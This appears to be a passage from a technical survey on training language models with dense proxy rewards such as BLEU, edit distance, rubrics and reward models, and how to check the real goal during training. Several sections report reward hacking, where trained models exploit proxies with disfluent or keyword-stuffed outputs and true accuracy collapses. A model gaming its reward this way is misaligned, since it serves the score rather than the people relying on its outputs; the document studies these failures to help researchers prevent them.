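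They also prove that, for any starting policy, training on some perfectly accurate reward takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while training on some almost entirely inaccurate reward raises it fairly quickly. The slow reward gives nearly the same score to every output the policy is likely to write, whereas the fast one gives a single good output a much higher score than all the others. The second result assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable logit for each whole output, and both results assume exact gradients and very small steps. The results show that accuracy alone does not guarantee fast improvement, but they do not show that accurate rewards are usually slow.

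The film-quotation task is a real case of the same kind. Exact match was the true reward, so its accuracy was 100%, but at a success rate of 0.5% its variance was only 0.005. Edit distance gives different scores to failures that exact match scores equally. If no two failures tied under edit distance, it would agree with exact match only on the roughly 1% of sampled pairs that contain one success and one failure. Training on edit distance still produced far more exact matches than training on exact match did.

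### Seven rewards for one model

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a strong reward model standing in for human preferences as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and other models' outputs. They made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. These are four of the seven rewards, all put on the same scale:

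| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained only on other outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), one proxy worked better than the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated with variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on the policy's outputs at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations are rough because they come from only six proxies, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow.

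The effect may be weaker with GRPO. The algorithm in this experiment compares each output's reward with the rewards of the other outputs for the same prompt, but doesn't divide by their spread. GRPO does, which would cancel out a uniform shrinking of the reward differences. In the example with four outputs, the best one would get an advantage of 1.34 under the first proxy and 1.70 under the second, so almost all of the 450-fold difference would disappear. Low variance would still matter when outputs tie exactly or when noise makes up most of the remaining spread.

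These results cover only six epochs of training, so they indicate its speed rather than its final outcome. Razin and colleagues warn that in longer runs on a proxy, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall.

### When a near miss earns more

A proxy can also change which policy scores highest. Suppose policy A always produces a near miss that scores 0.9 on the proxy. Policy B is exactly right half the time, scoring 1, and otherwise scores 0.6, for an average of 0.8. Training on the proxy favours A, even though A never gives a right answer and B averages 0.5 on exact match.

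More training doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose a model has to estimate a number that, given the prompt, is equally likely to be 10 or 20. The proxy is 1 − d²/250, where d is the distance from the right number. A guess of 15 is always off by 5 and scores 0.9. A guess of 10 scores 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half, for an average of 0.8. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to answer 15 every time, even though 15 is never the right number.

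If the model could learn the right answer for certain, the conflict would disappear, because a correct output would score 1 every time. The film quotation is such a task, but there the KL penalty can preserve a near miss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give the standard formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β:

probability of an output ∝ its probability under the reference model × e^(reward / β)

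Under edit distance, the exact string scores 1 and the near miss with an added apostrophe scores 0.986. If β is 0.01, this difference multiplies the odds of the exact string by only 4.3, whereas exact match would multiply them by e^100. If the reference model wrote the apostrophe 20 times as often as it left it out, the best policy under edit distance would still write the near miss almost five times as often as the right string.

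This calculation uses raw rewards. GRPO's division would enlarge the difference between the two spellings if the group contained only those two, but much less if it also contained far worse outputs. The calculation supports Clay and colleagues' suspicion that edit distance gave too little extra reward for the last correction.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Some intermediate rewards are safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied agents that move through a series of states and collect rewards along the way. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state a value Φ, called its potential, and adds a bonus for each move:

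bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the factor by which the task discounts later rewards, and it is 1 if there is no discounting.

In lecture slides on that paper, Klassen (2016) explains the danger of other bonuses with the example of a bicycle that must reach a goal. Each step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can collect more by riding in circles than by reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle, the agent did this, circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. With a potential-based bonus, the step back would also lose the 3 points that the step forward had gained.

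When a language model writes, the state is the text so far. Suppose Φ is the BLEU score of the unfinished text, which rises from 0 to 0.2 and then 0.5 before falling to 0.4 at the last word. The bonuses are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1. Without discounting, the guarantee holds only if Φ returns to 0 after the text ends, which adds a final bonus of −0.4. The bonuses then sum to zero, as they would for any output, so they can't change which complete text earns the most.

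Adding BLEU to the final reward leaves out that last subtraction, so an output gains reward for its BLEU score whether or not it is correct. If correctness is worth 1 and BLEU has a weight of 2, a wrong output with a BLEU of 0.9 earns 1.8, more than the 1.4 earned by a correct output with a BLEU of 0.2. A weight below 1 would keep every correct output ahead of every wrong one, but this depends on choosing the weight well. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that only potential-based bonuses are safe to add without further assumptions about the task.

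The safe bonuses from potential-based shaping would not solve ordinary GRPO's main problem, which is that failed outputs in a group tie. GRPO adds up the reward for each whole output, and the bonuses add the same total to every output in a group. Subtracting the group's mean removes that total, so a group of failures would still tie. Potential-based shaping can help only an algorithm that credits individual steps separately. BLEU breaks ties because it gives complete outputs different totals, which is also why it can change the best policy.

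### Overlap rewards and human judgement

Researchers have trained text generators on overlap metrics since the mid-2010s, with mixed results whenever people judged the output.

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used BLEU and ROUGE-2 as rewards because the models would be tested on those metrics. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ texts of ten words, so an untrained policy would almost never find a good one. They therefore began with a supervised model and only gradually let it learn from its own outputs. The method beat supervised training on summarisation, translation and image captioning. Those gains were in automatic scores, so they don't show that readers would have preferred the new texts.

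*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a large translation model that Google refined with reinforcement learning. BLEU improved, but human ratings did not. The reward was GLEU, a variant of BLEU for single sentences. GLEU counts the sequences of one to four words that the output shares with the reference, divides that count by the total number of such sequences in each text, and takes the lower result. Zero counts are not a problem for GLEU, but it can still rank sentences wrongly. In the pleural-effusion example, it gives 0.59 to the sentence with the wrong side and 0.55 to the correct one that omits the size.

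Part of Google's BLEU gain may have come from better control of length. On an English-to-French development set, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0 when the search for the best translation used no length correction, but only from 31.4 to 32.2 when each model used its best correction. The model had apparently learned from the reward to stop leaving things out, and a simple adjustment to the search could partly achieve the same effect.

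In 2017, Paulus, Xiong and Socher found that their summarisation model got its best ROUGE scores when trained on ROUGE alone, but people found those summaries less readable than the supervised model's. A version trained on both ROUGE and the supervised objective did better with readers. Gehrmann describes a wider pattern in which overlap rewards led models to produce disfluent text that scored well, and researchers responded by mixing in supervised training or adding other rewards.

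Choshen and colleagues (2019) questioned whether the reward caused the gains at all. According to the summary in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021), they argued that reinforcement learning might improve translation mainly by changing the shape of the model's output distribution, for example by concentrating probability on outputs that were already likely. The dispute was about the cause of gains in the metric, not in human ratings. Kiegeland and Kreutzer tested a wider range of settings and found evidence against the claim; exploration and reward scaling both made a difference. The random-reward runs on chat requests also count against it as a general explanation, since training on BLEU improved the Qwen models far more than training on random rewards did.

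### Human ratings of BLEU-trained translations

Shu and colleagues (2021) compared training translation models on smoothed BLEU with training them on BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings. Training on BLEU raised BLEU by only 0.1 to 0.9 points on four language pairs. Training on BLEURT raised BLEURT much more but lowered BLEU on three of the four pairs.

For three of the language pairs, crowd workers compared translations with a reference and judged how much of the meaning was right (adequacy), how well the text read (fluency) and whether anything was missing (coverage). Each cell below gives the percentages of comparisons that the first model won and lost; the rest were ties.

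| Comparison | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-trained against baseline | 26 to 16 | 21 to 17 | 22 to 16 |
| BLEURT-trained against baseline | 24 to 22 | 21 to 21 | 23 to 17 |
| BLEURT-trained against BLEU-trained | 27 to 23 | 23 to 23 | 25 to 22 |

Against the baseline, the BLEU-trained models did better on adequacy and about equally well on coverage, although Shu and colleagues conclude that BLEURT training tends to improve both. Human ratings therefore seem to have risen with BLEU, unlike in Google's experiment. The evidence is weak, because each row covers at most 150 comparisons, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as 26 to 16 about 8% of the time.

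The Japanese-to-English results show that BLEU can change a lot when human ratings barely move. Training on BLEURT lowered BLEU from 28.8 to 20.8, which is a huge drop in translation research. Yet the workers rated the result only slightly worse than the baseline on adequacy (26% wins, 29% losses) and slightly better on coverage (22% wins, 20% losses). *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases (2019)* reports a similar disagreement between BLEU and human judgement for a model that corrects other systems' translations. People judged the corrected versions better in every case, but BLEU fell on test sets where the references were translations.

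Researchers have since moved towards rewards that measure meaning. In *Comparing BERT-based Reward Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation*, Nakatani, Kajiwara and Ninomiya (2022) replaced BLEU with scores from neural models because BLEU agrees poorly with human ratings. Gehrmann writes that such metrics greatly reduced reward hacking, since relevant words strung together without fluent context no longer scored well. These metrics still make errors. In an example that Shu and colleagues constructed, two translations that differed only in a wrong surname got very different BLEURT scores.

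### Metric overfitting in structured documents

A December 2025 experiment shows a milder form of the problem in a current model. In *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues used GRPO to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to translate software manuals. The manuals contain XML tags, which mark headings, links and other parts of a page, and the translation has to keep them in place.

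The researchers tried several rewards, including BLEU on the text without its tags, a similarity score for the tag structure, and an exact-match check on that structure. Using a metric as the reward generally raised that metric the most. But the BLEU reward did not produce the largest gain in COMET, a neural metric that also measures translation quality. Song and colleagues call this "reward overfitting".

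| Translation | BLEU before | BLEU after | COMET before | COMET after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 49.66 | 49.78 | 86.47 | 86.32 |
| Chinese to English | 56.41 | 57.71 | 85.34 | 85.41 |
| English to Japanese | 39.11 | 39.51 | 88.22 | 88.09 |
| Japanese to English | 52.19 | 53.12 | 85.96 | 86.05 |

BLEU rose in all four translation directions, but COMET fell very slightly in the two out of English. On a simpler version of the documents, with tags only inside sentences, both metrics rose in every direction. A gain on one metric may therefore not carry over to another, but the experiment doesn't show that BLEU made the translations worse.

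The damage to structure was more visible in translations from English to Japanese, where the BLEU reward lowered the share of documents with exactly the right tags from 84.2% to 82.6%, while the structural similarity reward raised it to 88.4%. BLEU did not measure tags in this setup, so the reward did not penalise tag errors.

Song and colleagues argue that the KL penalty prevents degenerate solutions that serve a single metric. The penalty limits how far the model can move, but it applies equally to changes that improve the translation and changes that only raise its score. Their human evaluation can't show whether the penalty prevented such solutions, because it compared the trained model with a prompted one, not with the supervised model that training started from. One annotator preferred the trained model's page in 29 of 60 cases and the prompted model's in 13.

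### Errors at the top of the scale

A proxy's errors on high-scoring outputs matter more as training continues, because training makes those outputs more common, while errors on low-scoring outputs matter less as the policy stops producing them. Zhang and colleagues express this mathematically.

They rank a reference model's outputs by true quality from 0 to 1 and assume the proxy changes only their order. They apply the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. A weaker penalty lets the policy move further from the reference model and concentrate on outputs that the proxy ranks highly. The table shows their result for three proxies: one that ranks all outputs correctly, one that reverses the order of the worst 30%, and one that reverses the order of the best 30%. The win rate is the chance that the trained policy's output is better than the reference model's.

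| KL divergence | Correct order | Worst 30% reversed | Best 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.65 | 0.807 | 0.805 | 0.750 |
| 1.30 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.775 |
| 2.00 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.749 |
| 2.91 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.720 |

Reversing the order of the worst outputs makes almost no difference. Reversing the order of the best ones has little effect at first, but the win rate peaks and then falls as the policy moves further away. This is over-optimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising while true quality declines. The average proxy score would follow the "correct order" column in all three cases, so the reward curve would not show the decline.

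Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such curves in 2023 with learned reward models. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the change in true reward with d × (a − b × ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants a and b depend on the reward model. This curve also rises and then falls.

The theory of Zhang and colleagues assumes that two outputs of equal quality always get the same proxy score. BLEU doesn't meet this condition, since two correct sentences about the same effusion scored 1 and 0.194. But the theory still suggests why BLEU can be useful early and harmful later. BLEU easily separates a real answer from one that ignores the request, but among good answers it may mostly measure how closely each follows the reference's wording.

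Zhang and colleagues used rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks for each answer. Another model, GPT-4.1, wrote the first rubrics from the prompts alone, then refined them by comparing pairs of strong answers and adding criteria that distinguished between them. For a patient with serious symptoms, for example, it added a criterion that the answer must recommend urgent imaging.

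The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each set of rubrics. On medical questions, the trained model's win rate against a stronger Qwen model was 21.7% with the first rubrics and 34.4% with rubrics refined on four varied pairs of strong answers. Its score on HealthBench, a test with criteria written by experts, rose from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer training, models trained with the first rubrics, or with rubrics refined on only one pair, peaked early, then declined quickly on both measures. With the fully refined rubrics, the decline still happened, but only late in training.

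GPT-4.1 also judged the win rates, and this favours the rubrics it wrote. The HealthBench results are better evidence because they use criteria written by other people.

### Do strong models and short training remove the danger?

Many of the worst examples come from old, weak models. Today's models already write fluently, a KL penalty keeps them close to their starting point, and developers usually stop training after a few epochs. One could reasonably expect such a model to learn what is useful in a proxy before it learns to exploit its flaws.

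Some evidence supports this view. In the table of win rates, even the proxy that ranks the best outputs in reverse order brings a large gain at a small KL divergence. The structured-document model showed only slight overfitting, and the annotators who compared chat answers from BLEU-trained models saw no sign of crude hacking. Some dramatic failures also depend on outputs that a good model would hardly ever write, such as the keyword list that scored higher on RadGraph F1 than a readable report.

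But a strong model's outputs are also harder for a proxy to rank, because more of them lie near the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues measured how often their first rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on which of two answers was better. Agreement was 66.2% on pairs from the base model but 40.3% on pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Ties counted as errors, so the rubrics often failed to identify the better answer, but didn't necessarily prefer the worse one in most cases. Refining the rubrics with four varied pairs raised agreement on the Qwen3-8B pairs only to 47.9%.

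BLEU has the same weakness. Shu and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis of a translation competition in which nearly all automatic metrics stopped correlating with human ratings, or even correlated negatively, when the comparison included only the top few systems. In the chat experiments, training on BLEU made only one model worse on average, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was the one that already followed instructions well.

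Short training offers protection, but no fixed number of steps counts as short. Performance on the real goal peaks at a point that depends on the proxy, the model and the strength of the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues found that the same model peaked at very different points with different rubrics. The proxy score can't locate the peak because it keeps rising afterwards. In Guo and colleagues' X-ray run without a KL penalty, BLEU-4 had risen, and only the fall in CheXpert F1 showed the problem.

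## Ways to use a dense proxy and still check the real goal

A trainer who uses a proxy also needs the task metric, or something closer to the real goal, to notice when the outputs start to get worse. The trainer can add the task metric to the reward, replace the proxy with it partway through training, or leave it out of the reward and use it only to choose which checkpoint to keep.

### Averaging an exact check with an overlap score

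The simplest way to combine rewards is to average them. In *Med-U1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with three and seven billion parameters to answer medical questions. They considered BLEU for open-ended questions, but it gave almost no reward to short correct answers. In one example, the reference was a 20-word sentence giving the ratio of fetal to placental weight as about 6:1. The model answered with only the ratio and got a BLEU score of 0.01. They attributed the low score to n-gram matching, but the brevity penalty alone would be enough to cause it. For a one-word answer and a 20-word reference, the penalty multiplies the score by e^(1 − 20), or about six billionths.

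They replaced BLEU with the average of ROUGE-L and a score they call exact match, and compared this with each score alone on the smaller model:

| Reward | ROUGE-L | "Exact match" |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2 | 52.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.3 | 61.5 |
| "Exact match" | 24.1 | 61.8 |
| Average of the two | 39.7 | 69.8 |

Averaging the two rewards kept nearly all of the gain in ROUGE-L and scored about 8 points higher on "exact match" than either reward alone. Zhang and colleagues think that training on "exact match" alone overfitted the model to short reference answers. Despite its name, though, this score must give credit for partial matches. If it counted only answers identical to the reference, the average ROUGE-L could not be lower than it, because each identical answer has a ROUGE-L of 1.

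The averaged reward was also binary. An answer received 1 if its average was above 0.5 and −1 otherwise, so improving from 0.1 to 0.4 did not change the reward. The cut-off was 0.4 for ROUGE-L alone and 0.7 for "exact match" alone, so the runs differed in strictness as well as in metric. Both columns also measure overlap with a reference, which doesn't show whether a doctor would accept the answer.

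If the trainer keeps the grading, the weights decide whether a near miss can beat a correct answer. Let w be the weight on correctness:

reward = w × correctness + (1 − w) × overlap

A wrong answer scores higher than a correct one if its overlap is higher by more than w / (1 − w).

| Weight on correctness | Lead in overlap that a wrong answer needs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 |
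| 0.5 or more | 1 or more, which is impossible |

A wrong answer can score higher than a correct one when a separate check accepts answers that differ from the reference. *LambdaPO* (2026), for example, adds the ROUGE-L overlap between the model's reasoning and a reference solution to a right-or-wrong reward. If correctness had a weight below 0.5, a wrong solution that follows the reference closely could score higher than a correct one that uses an unusual method. This can't happen if correctness means matching the reference exactly, because the correct answer then has full overlap.

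Even when every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, training can still discourage a correct answer. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that a correct output can get a negative advantage under a mixed reward. Suppose w is 0.5 and a group has three correct answers with overlaps of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and one wrong answer with an overlap of 0.8. The advantages are 0.98, 0.98, −0.67 and −1.28, so training makes the third correct answer less likely. If the reward were correctness alone, that answer's advantage would be 0.58.

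But weighting the proxy more heavily than correctness sometimes works better. *AdaReasoner* (2026) describes a model that learns to use visual tools, with one reward for tool use and another for accuracy. On a visual planning task, accuracy after 100 steps was 71.5% with no tool reward and 70.6% when the tool reward had half the weight of accuracy. It rose to 78.7% with equal weights and 93.3% when the tool reward had twice the weight. The heavier weight probably helped because good tool use on this task leads almost directly to the right answer.

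### Using the proxy only to break ties

A safer design uses the proxy only to rank correct outputs against each other and wrong outputs against each other. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) combines a rule-based checker for maths answers with a learned reward model. It rescales the reward model's scores to run from −0.05 to 0.05 among a prompt's wrong answers and from 0.95 to 1.05 among its correct ones, so a wrong answer always scores lower than a correct one.

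They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers:

| Reward | Four maths benchmarks | Problems with hard-to-check answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Checker only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Equal-weight average | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Tie-breaking | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Tie-breaking and extra weight for some prompts | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The version without prompt weights is the fairest comparison with the equal-weight average, and it did better by 2.1 and 8.0 points. The last column covers 250 problems, so each score there has a standard error of about 3 points.

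The extra gain from the prompt weights is harder to interpret. Each weight multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by the same number, which ordinary GRPO would cancel when it divides by the spread of rewards within the group. The extra gain must therefore come from a version of GRPO without this division, or from chance differences between runs.

The same division affects the tie-breaker. In a group with both correct and wrong answers, the tie-breaker's range of 0.1 is small compared with the reward gap between them. But if every answer is wrong, the division magnifies the proxy's small differences, so the method depends on the proxy ranking wrong answers sensibly. It apparently did for Tao and colleagues, since grading the wrong answers helped more than grading the correct ones.

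Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, had the opposite result with partial credit for physics answers. A correct answer earned 1. Any answer could earn 0.10 for filling in the answer box, 0.15 for recognisable units and 0.20 for a well-formed fraction, with the total capped at 1. (Breaking a conservation law cost 0.25.) No wrong answer could earn more than 0.45. In one group of eight, four answers gave the correct force of 19.6 newtons and four were wrong:

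| Wrong answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 42.0, with units and a fraction | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 42.0, with a fraction | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| 19.8, with units | 0.25 | −0.96 |
| No final answer | 0 | −1.59 |

These advantages are calculated from the listed rewards using the population standard deviation, and they differ slightly from those in the paper. Training would discourage the answer 19.8, which is only a small slip, more than twice as strongly as a neatly presented 42.0. Across the training data, partial credit changed the order of 14.3% of the pairs within groups, and 87% of those changes were among wrong answers.

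At the same training step, the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward scored 4.9 to 8.9 points higher on three of four open-ended benchmarks and 0.7 points lower on the fourth. Yang compared the two rewards with only one random seed. On the benchmark with the largest gap, three runs with the right-or-wrong reward had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so chance could account for much of that gap.

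*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) avoids the problem by ranking only correct answers. A language model compares them side by side and sorts them into tiers, and each answer earns credit for those it beats. With one answer on top, two tied in the middle and one at the bottom, the bonuses are 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5 after subtracting the mean. If fewer than two answers are correct, there is no bonus. Ranking only correct answers avoids rewarding well-presented mistakes, but it doesn't help with prompts that the model being trained never solves.

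### Ignoring the proxy below a cut-off

A cut-off is useful when a proxy is reliable only at the top of its range. For software patches, Wang and colleagues set text similarities below 0.5 to zero. A cut-off can also turn a graded score into a pass-or-fail check, as in the medical training.

Tao and colleagues tested different cut-offs for the reward model's scores on 750 answers to hard-to-check maths problems. The last column gives J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, J multiplies the useful signal.

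| Check | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, cut-off 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| Reward model, cut-off 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |
| Reward model, cut-off 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 0.50 |
| Reward model, cut-off 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |
| Best rule-based checker | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |

Raising the cut-off mostly means accepting fewer wrong answers but rejecting more correct ones. Cut-offs of 3 and 5 have almost the same J, but 5 is probably safer because it accepts fewer wrong answers, and a policy can learn to produce the wrong answers that pass. These rates come from the answers of three untrained models, so they may not hold once a policy has trained against the cut-off.

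### Starting with the proxy and ending with the task metric

In the film-quotation experiment, edit distance was the better reward while successes were very rare, and exact match was better once the model succeeded 14% of the time. A schedule that starts with edit distance and then switches to exact match is meant to combine both benefits, with the edit-distance phase replacing the supervised warm start.

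The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes two methods that start with a dense proxy and then reward the real goal. DELTA-Code first rewards programs for the share of tests they pass, then rewards only those that pass every test. SRL first rewards steps that resemble an expert's, then correct outcomes. *ExpRL* (2026) first uses a language model to grade attempts by how close they come to a reference solution, then moves to ordinary training on final answers.

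If training switches from the proxy to the task metric too early, groups go back to scoring zero on every output. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a useful quantity to watch, the share of prompts whose sampled outputs don't all get the same reward. The trainer can calculate this share for the task metric while still training on the proxy. With eight outputs per group, about half the groups contain at least one success once the success rate reaches 8.3%.

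If training switches away from the proxy too late, the policy may already have learned to exploit it. In *DHRCL* (2026), which trains models to write code, changing stages according to trends during training worked better than changing at preset points or using a fixed mixture of the rewards.

The change can be gradual. *ToolRL* (2025) found that smooth changes in the scale of the rewards worked better than abrupt ones. *DocPO* (2026) raises a graded score to a power that grows during training, so near misses earn less and less. Applied to the film quotation, this would address the weakness of edit distance. Suppose a group contains the exact string, two copies with the extra apostrophe (0.986 each) and a poor attempt that scores 0.3:

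| Power | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.986, 0.986, 0.3 | 0.61, 0.56, 0.56, −1.73 |
| 50 | 1, 0.48, 0.48, 0 | 1.44, −0.03, −0.03, −1.39 |

Training at first encourages the near misses almost as much as the exact string, but later encourages only the exact string. Changing the power has no effect in a group that contains only those two spellings, because dividing by the spread cancels the change.

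*Think Outside the Policy* (2025) protects against reward hacking in another way. It gives a bonus for expert-like answers only if they are correct, and steadily reduces that bonus to zero over the training run.

A model can keep behaviour it learned in the first stage after the reward for it is removed. In Dong and colleagues' second stage, which rewarded only the final answer, their model kept making three to five tool calls per sample, while a model trained without the first stage continued to make about one. The researchers wanted this behaviour, but unwanted behaviour could last just as long if the task metric doesn't penalise it. Unnecessary tables persisted in the simulated database queries for this reason.

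### Choosing checkpoints by the task metric

A task metric that is too coarse or noisy to train on can still show when training should stop. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, trains the model on a proxy based on surface features and logs the true reward without using it in the update.

Frequent checks on the real goal matter because performance can collapse quickly. When Tao and colleagues trained a model using only a reward model's scores, on problems with hard-to-check answers, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems, was about 75% at step 50, below 20% at step 100 and close to zero at step 150. Evaluating and saving the model every 50 steps would have preserved the version with 75% accuracy, which a 150-step interval would have missed.

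The metric that selects checkpoints also has to resemble the goal. Yang used 1,000 multiple-choice questions to decide when to stop training. On those questions, the partial-credit model scored 78.3% and the right-or-wrong model 78.0%. On open-ended olympiad problems, the partial-credit model scored 19.2% and the right-or-wrong model 25.6%. Choosing between the rewards by multiple-choice score would therefore have favoured the one that did worse on the olympiad problems.

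Repeatedly selecting checkpoints on the same validation questions also overfits to those questions, even though they never enter the reward. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60%. On 500 validation questions, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 measurements will be about 1.87 standard errors too high on average, which gives the chosen checkpoint a measured accuracy of about 64.1%. With 100 checkpoints, 20 from each of five rewards, this rises to about 65.5%.

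Checkpoints from one run tend to get the same questions right, which reduces the effect. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the excess is half as large. Using more questions also reduces it. With 2,000 independent questions, the best of 20 checkpoints would appear to score about 62%. Resetting to the best checkpoint, as Guo and colleagues did, gives the validation set more influence because later training starts from the selected model.

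A separate test set, used once after every choice is final, gives an estimate without this bias. If the trainer changes the reward after seeing the result, the test set becomes another validation set.

The training data must also not contain the test questions, even in reworded form. Yang compared a public training set with six physics benchmarks. A search for shared five-word sequences found no duplicates, but an embedding search, with a language model checking the matches, found 134 near-duplicates.

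### Screening a reward before training

The trainer can rule out some bad rewards before any training by sampling groups of outputs from the starting model, scoring the same outputs with every candidate reward, and checking four things.

The first figure is the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward, since these give GRPO nothing to learn from. The second is the share of tied pairs, which shows coarseness that the first doesn't always show. In a group of eight with one success, the rewards differ, but 21 of the 28 pairs tie. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) measured the share of tied pairs for two ways of scoring answers against a rubric. The new method lowered it from 5.8% to 3.6% on medical questions, and from 20.6% to 19.1% on science questions.

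The third is whether the proxy and the task metric agree on which output is better. Tao and colleagues tested this at one training step, on groups that contained both correct and wrong answers. On average, the reward model scored a correct answer above a wrong one 79% of the time. In 13.7% of groups, it was at best slightly better than chance. This test can't measure how well the reward model ranks wrong answers against each other, which it must do to break ties.

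The last is the score of deliberately bad outputs, such as an empty answer, a copy of the question or a shuffled list of keywords. RadGraph F1 would fail this check, because the keyword list scored higher on it than a readable X-ray report.

**An example with invented numbers.** Suppose a model writes four answers to each of three questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
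| Task metric | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Overlap score | 0.62, 0.48, 0.51, 0.30 | 0.41, 0.35, 0.35, 0.22 | 0.55, 0.58, 0.40, 0.33 |
| Keyword score | 1, 1, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1, 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 |

The screen gives these results, including for a mixture of the task metric and a fifth of the overlap score:

| Check | Task metric | Overlap | Keywords | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
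| Groups with no spread | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Tied pairs | 11 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Correct answer ranked above wrong one | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Score of a shuffled keyword list | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 |

The keyword score agrees perfectly with the task metric but gives full marks to nonsense. The overlap score separates almost every pair but puts two of the seven in the wrong order. The mixture does best, but on the second question the advantages would depend on overlap alone. The task metric can't show whether the overlap ranking makes sense there, so a person who can judge the answers would have to rank some of them.

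A real screen needs far more outputs, because estimating an agreement of about 71% to within 5 percentage points takes around 320 independent pairs. Pairs from the same group are not independent.

### A screen tested on search queries

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, screened rewards by how much their scores varied, then trained on them. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrites a user's question as a search query. Before training, they sampled eight rewrites of each question from the model, ran each search once and applied every reward to the same results.

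The binary reward is 1 if a passage containing the answer appears near the top of the results. A stepped reward divides the retrieval score into bands. The graded reward depends on the ranks of the passages that contain the answer, so a single such passage scores 0.47 at rank 1, 0.23 at rank 3 and 0.16 at rank 7. It then reduces the score of rewrites that drop words from the question or are badly formed. The last version adds a language model's scores on a rubric that the team developed from expert judgments of about 100 rewrites.

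| Method | Groups with spread | Answer in top 3 | Answer in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | – | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Rewriting by prompting alone | – | 67.9% | 80.6% |
| Binary reward | 6.5% | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Stepped reward | 17.5% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Graded reward | 41.4% | 71.9% | 82.0% |
| Graded reward and rubric (15% weight) | 44.6% | 74.0% | 83.9% |

The binary reward that Bansal and colleagues call sparse was mainly coarse here. Prompting alone put an answer in the top ten 80.6% of the time, and they found that all eight rewrites failed in only 18.3% of groups. So in most of the tied groups, every rewrite probably succeeded.

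More spread went with better results among the first three rewards, but it did not guarantee a useful model. The graded reward produced spread in more than six times as many groups as the binary reward, yet the model trained on it did no better than leaving the question unchanged. Adding the rubric barely changed the spread but raised the top-3 result by about 2 points. Rubric weights of 30% and 45% worked almost as well as 15%.

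The graded runs replaced tied groups with new samples and the binary run did not, which gave the graded rewards an advantage in the comparison. This difference can't explain the gain from the rubric, because the runs with and without the rubric both replaced tied groups.

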